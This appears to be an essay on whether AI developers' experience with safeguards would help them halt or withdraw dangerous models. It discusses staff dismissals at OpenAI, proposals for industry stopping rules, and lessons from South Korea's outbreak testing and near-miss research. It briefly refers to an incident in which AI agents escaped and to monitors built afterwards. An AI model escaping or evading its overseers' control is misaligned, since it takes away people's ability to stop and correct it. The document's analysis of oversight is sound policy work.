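The effect on escalation depends more on what the remaining employees believe about the dismissals than on what happened. The three wrote that the dismissals, and how OpenAI had communicated about them, were making former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR or give outside auditors less access. So far this is a fear, and the three have an obvious interest in how people see their dismissal. But if employees cannot tell whether a colleague was dismissed for leaking secrets or for being too frank with an auditor, it is safest for them to say less to auditors.

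The letter went to several oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). This committee judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it can base its judgment only on what employees are willing to tell it.

The dismissals also raise the question of how long abilities built in a crisis last. Less than three months after the break-in, OpenAI had lost two people who had studied it closely. The company still has its new monitors and written rules, but it is harder to replace people who know how the agents escaped and which early warnings the company misread.

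### Stopping rules for more than one company

In the summer, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in a letter to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter (Fortune, 2026). On November 30, the leaders of the two companies published separate proposals for shared rules.

Dario Amodei's plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and it would give the government power over training as well as release. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, sets out its main parts:

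- Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally.
- The government, or third parties it licensed, would test models and could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors do.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
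- Models that passed a capability threshold could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

The first of these would cover models like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, which the public never used. The power to block training would go further than anything the government did in June. In a second article, Parekh calls the combination of outside testing and capability thresholds something close to a license to train. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, to prevent arbitrary or secretive ones. The June order shows why a company would want such a process. An export control is a blunt response to a jailbreak because it restricts users by nationality, regardless of what they do with the model.

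Amodei suggested that the law set the waiting period at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment, during which it can use the new model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. The period is meant to give the people who protect a model a head start on those who use it to build a stronger one.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's two-week wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that, once AI systems improve themselves, six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach an extremely dangerous level of capability. Anthropic's waits would then total 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, a much more useful amount of time, though only if safety researchers know what to do with it.

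Amodei still considers a general halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it. The disagreement matters most at the graver thresholds. A rule that requires matching safeguards will cause delays if careful work can always make the next model safe enough. If it sometimes can't, the rule becomes a ban of unknown length, and an agency would need enough independence to enforce it against some of the richest companies in the country.

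In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for the broader aim of limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on the limits and raise them only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Parekh points out that the essay includes no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Without these, each developer would still decide for itself whether to stop, under the competitive pressure that the agreement is supposed to relieve.

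The same essay somewhat supports the capacity argument. According to Parekh, OpenAI disclosed there that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, which fits the brief Chinese press report from that month. OpenAI had therefore stopped some of its most important work twice in one season.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics suspect that the companies proposing these rules would benefit from them. Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for instance by obtaining rules that only established companies can afford to follow. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has said that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers.

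Amodei replied that it depends on what a regulation contains, Fortune (2026) reported in August. He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, and many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or cheap training runs.

That protects a small startup, but it does little for a company that has just become big enough to challenge the leaders. It would have to meet standards for classifiers, security and monitoring that Anthropic and OpenAI have spent more than a year learning to meet. If the capacity argument is right, the charge of capture has some merit, because the experience that makes strict rules feasible for these companies also gives them a head start under them.

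The charge applies less well to the waiting period, because only a company whose model advances the frontier would have to wait, and its competitors could use the time to catch up.

Other critics want more regulation and don't trust the industry to design it. Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's first essay on the subject in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agreed that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's plan, which leaves the pace to the companies, than to Amodei's November plan, which would let an agency overrule them.

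A legislature could reduce the advantage to established companies by writing rules about results. For example, it could require that a well-funded team of attackers fail to get dangerous help from a model, and let each developer decide how to achieve that. The agency enforcing the rules would then need testers as good as the companies' own, and many people with that experience currently work for the companies.

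## What other fields show about routine practice and rare disasters

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether learning one task makes people better at another. They call this near transfer when the tasks are much alike, such as driving a car and driving a van, and far transfer when the tasks seem to have little in common. The capacity argument depends on both, because a developer's next release with safeguards will closely resemble its last one, while halting a training run or withdrawing a model is a rather different job.

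In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), Barnett and Ceci argued that the long debate over whether learning carries over to distant tasks had stalled because researchers were vague about how the old and new tasks differed, and so compared studies in which they differed in quite different ways. They proposed nine dimensions for describing those differences, three about what a person learned and six about the setting. They thought it misguided to look for a single measure of how well learning carries over to distant tasks.

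Their scheme describes individual learners, so it applies only loosely to a company. The table below uses it to compare two things a developer might do after activating safeguards several times. The entries are rough judgments.

| Dimension | Next release with safeguards | Halting or withdrawing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of skill | Set procedures, such as retraining a classifier | Mostly judgment, such as how much doubt justifies stopping |
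| Change in performance | Doing the same work faster and better | Choosing a different course |
| Demands on memory | The framework prompts each step | Someone has to notice that the usual response no longer fits |
| Subject | The same field or a neighboring one | Possibly a kind of harm that has never happened |
| Place | Products that customers use | Often research systems inside the company |
| Time since practice | Months | Unknown, perhaps years |
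| Purpose | Getting a product out | Keeping one back |
| People involved | Teams that share a deadline | Executives, investors and perhaps officials, with conflicting interests |
| Form of the work | Tests, reports and scheduled reviews | Partly the same, but also alarms that call for a decision within minutes |

Halting is further from past practice in every row, but some of these differences are easier to overcome. Engineers who have built classifiers for a public product can adapt them to a research cluster, as OpenAI did for Astra. The differences in purpose and people look harder to overcome, because a team that has always worked toward a launch has had little practice arguing against one.

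### How South Korea learned to test quickly

South Korea is one of the clearest cases of an institution that did better in a large emergency because of a smaller one. In May 2015, a businessman came home from Bahrain with Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease, and visited three hospitals before anyone suspected it. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. Five patients accounted for 153 of the infections (Kim, 2022, *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*), so diagnosing one patient late could lead to many more infections.

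At first, only South Korea's national disease agency could test for MERS. According to *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025), the agency added 17 local government laboratories on May 30, five commercial laboratories on June 3 and 40 hospitals on June 6. Demand for tests kept rising even after cases began to fall, because the laboratories had not been able to keep up. There were no approved test kits, so hospitals had to use products sold only for research, and it took time to find out which were accurate.

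A special committee of the National Assembly then held nine hearings on what had gone wrong, summoned doctors and directors from the affected hospitals, and asked the national auditor to investigate. The health ministry published a report subtitled *Learning From MERS*. Lawmakers and officials gave the disease agency more authority and created an emergency procedure for approving unlicensed test kits. *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* (Lee, 2020) reports that the budget for infectious diseases rose from $58 million to $135 million in 2016.

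The agency first used the new procedure in 2016, for the Zika virus. It needed about 60 days to get kits approved, recruit private laboratories and start testing there. For COVID-19, it needed 10:

- **January 20, 2020.** South Korea finds its first case.
- **January 28.** The agency invites manufacturers to submit test kits, and publishes its own testing method the next day to help them.
- **February 4.** Regulators approve the first kit.
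- **February 7.** Forty-seven medical institutions that have completed training and passed a proficiency test begin testing. National capacity rises from 2,000 people a day to 20,000.
- **February 20.** The agency starts testing about 9,000 members of a church in Daegu, where a large outbreak has begun.

Park and colleagues work for the agency whose success they describe, and the comparison with MERS is less favorable to the agency if response time is measured from the first case. Private laboratories joined in roughly two to three weeks after the first case in both outbreaks, but in 2015 that was near the peak, and their kits were of unknown quality. In 2020 they had evaluated kits and were ready almost two weeks before the outbreak in Daegu.

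The improvement since Zika is a good example of near transfer. Tests for both viruses used the same chemical technique, and the agency could reuse its detailed procedures for approving kits and selecting laboratories. Park and colleagues warn that a completely new kind of pathogen might take longer.

A comparison with the United States shows how specific such preparation can be. Congress had created an emergency approval procedure in 2004, after someone sent anthrax through the mail, and designed it mainly to get drugs and vaccines to people quickly after an attack. Both countries approved a COVID-19 test on February 4, 2020. By February 25 the United States had tested 425 cases and South Korea more than 35,000, according to figures from a congressional hearing that Kim cites. But the Korean procedure covered only tests and similar devices, and South Korea was much slower than the United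 States to authorize the new vaccines. Other factors, including a faulty early test kit, contributed to the American testing delay, but each country was quick at the task for which it had built its procedure.

South Korea's other preparations were less successful. *COVID-19 in South Korea* reports that many experts came to think them inadequate, partly because the country had not built specialized hospitals for infectious diseases. Some also thought the government should have banned entry from China early on. A ban would have been more drastic than testing, and better laboratories would not have made it any easier to decide on. But Lee notes that South Korea brought its first wave under control without long lockdowns. This favors the capacity argument because it suggests that a strong early response can sometimes make a drastic one unnecessary.

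### Whether better-prepared countries did better

One country's success could be luck, so it helps to compare many. The Global Health Security Index scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, and its partners released the first edition in October 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States scored highest, at 83.5.

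In an early study, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found that countries with higher scores had somewhat more reported COVID-19 deaths per million by July 2020, with a correlation of 0.31. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) The scores did not predict deaths once the researchers took account of how many people were over 65. They also did little to predict how soon a country found its first case, which depended mostly on how many travelers arrived from China.

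Two things distorted these comparisons. Well-prepared countries are better at counting their dead, and they tend to have older populations, which COVID-19 hit hardest. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both in 183 countries. They replaced reported deaths with estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number of COVID-19 deaths it would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate:

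ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (US death rate at age *i* × population at age *i*)

A country with 20,000 excess deaths gets a ratio of 2 if its age mix would have produced 10,000 at American rates. Before the age correction, the index had a correlation of 0.11 with excess death rates. Afterward, its correlation with the ratio was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to do better. After the researchers adjusted for national income, each additional five points on the index was associated with a ratio about 0.21 lower.

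The correlation of −0.39 is real but modest, accounting for about 15% of the variation between countries. It disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues switched to estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Many low-scoring countries have no reliable death records, so the result depends on which statistical model is used to estimate their deaths. Some of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

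*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Higher index scores again went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But the relationship weakened when the researchers looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, which suggests that the index partly measures wealth and strong institutions. The later studies therefore undermine the early finding that preparation was useless, but they don't establish how much it helped.

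The index is also only indirectly relevant to what AI developers have been doing, because it mostly lists plans and resources, and a country can have excellent plans it has never used. One indicator does cover whether countries exercise their response plans, but in the 2023 analysis its correlation with the death ratio was only −0.12, which could easily be chance, compared with −0.60 for government effectiveness. This doesn't show that exercises are useless, because a national score is a poor measure of how good they were or what they covered. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* notes that many countries had mostly practiced for influenza, possibly at the expense of readiness for other viruses.

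### How success can teach the wrong lesson

Practice can also do harm. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied events in which luck helped to prevent a failure. They suspected that people count these near misses as successes and so feel safer afterward.

In one experiment by Dillon and Tinsley, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through dangerous weather. Everyone saw data on how often the rover failed in such conditions, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. Someone can know the odds of failure and still worry less about them after hearing that things turned out fine before.

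The experiment's result resembles what Vaughan found at NASA before the Challenger disaster, but an experiment can show cause and effect in a way that a history cannot. Like other simulations, though, it put no real rover, career or company at risk.

How people describe a near miss seems to strongly affect how they respond to later risks. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), which reports later work on hazards such as hurricanes, found that people took more risks if they thought of the event as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they thought of it as one that almost happened. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", which fits the second description.

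An uneventful release is harder to classify, because the developer may not know why nothing went wrong. If the safeguards stopped every serious attacker, the release was a success, and the developer should feel somewhat safer. If no capable attacker happened to try, it was closer to a near miss.

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes another danger, the "competency trap", in which an organization gets good results from an inferior routine, keeps using it, and never gains enough experience with a better one to make switching worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can prepare a release with safeguards in three weeks. An orderly halt would disrupt ten weeks of work the first time, but only two once staff had practiced. For any one model, the company compares three weeks with ten and chooses the release. It then gets even better at releasing, but its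 first halt would still disrupt ten weeks of work.

This can happen without anyone being careless. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), March made the general point that getting better at existing procedures makes experimenting with others less attractive. This effect matters only where the familiar routine is inferior, and releasing a model with good safeguards is often the right choice. It becomes a problem at a threshold where those safeguards are no longer enough, because by then the alternative looks unusually unattractive.

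Both dangers are worse when there is little experience to correct them. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, considered how organizations learn from rare events. Organizations can examine each event in more detail and collect several interpretations of it, or they can imagine or simulate events that could have happened but didn't. March and colleagues pointed out that a near collision between planes is evidence of danger, because the planes came so close, and also of safety, because the pilots avoided it. More detail does not settle which lesson to draw. They cautioned that these methods are not guaranteed to produce valid knowledge, or even agreement.

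### When practice carried over

Practice carried over best where the later task resembled the earlier one. This condition has the strongest support. South Korea's testing procedure worked quickly for a virus that needed the same kind of test, and the American procedure worked better for vaccines than for tests. Practice at early thresholds should therefore help AI developers most with work that stays much the same at graver ones, such as retraining classifiers and vetting users.

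The Korean reforms also followed an unusually frank review of a failure. Going through an outbreak was apparently not enough by itself, since *Lessons Learned from Battling COVID-19* lists SARS and the H1N1 flu alongside MERS as outbreaks that South Korea had handled badly. The MERS hearings were public, and the questioners did not work for the hospitals or the disease agency. OpenAI published a detailed account of the Hugging Face break-in, but it wrote that account itself. Its earlier safeguard activations had produced no comparable public failure to investigate, so they offered less to learn from.

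The most obvious remedy for a competency trap is to rehearse the drastic act itself, so that people make their first clumsy attempt when little is at stake. *A COVID-19 Lockdown Tabletop Exercise in New Taipei City, Taiwan* describes how the city's government spent two weeks planning a lockdown in 2020, while local cases were still few, and then tried out the plan in a tabletop exercise. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* describes a World Health Organization exercise that began with a fictional flu outbreak and had officials practice recognizing the triggers for major decisions. *Navigating the dual dilemma between lives, rights and livelihoods* recounts that South Korea's disease agency ran a "wargame" about an unforeseen outbreak just before news of the outbreak in Wuhan.

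There is less evidence that such rehearsals work than there is for the other two conditions. They show that an institution can practice a step it hopes never to take, but not that practice leads it to act sooner or better. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised exercises that included a pause in training, which is the right kind of rehearsal if the people who would have to approve a real pause take part.

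### Where the comparison with AI developers breaks down

Expanding testing served the mission of South Korea's disease agency, which had no product to sell and no rival agency that stood to gain if it acted cautiously. An AI developer has both a product and rivals, so it could be capable of stopping and still decide not to. Studies of skill provide little evidence about that decision.

The agency also had nearly five years between MERS and COVID-19 to hold hearings, change the law and try out the new procedure on a milder threat. OpenAI went from its first activation for cybersecurity to its first Critical model in about seven months. And AI developers face attackers who deliberately look for ways around their classifiers, whereas viruses mutate without intent. So a procedure that stays useful for years in public health could go out of date much sooner at an AI company.

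Preparing is in some ways easier for AI developers than for health agencies. Developers can run thousands of simulated attacks in a day, copy a successful defense to every server at once, and replay an accident with a newer model, whereas health agencies cannot replay an epidemic.

None of these studies tested AI developers. The experiments concern individuals, the index concerns countries, and the work on competency traps is mostly theory about organizations in general. A developer could start to fill this gap by keeping the kind of record that makes the Korean case useful, noting how long each activation took from the first warning to working safeguards, and how long staff took to stop a training run in unannounced drills. If the activations got faster while the drills did not, the practice would not be carrying over to the drills.
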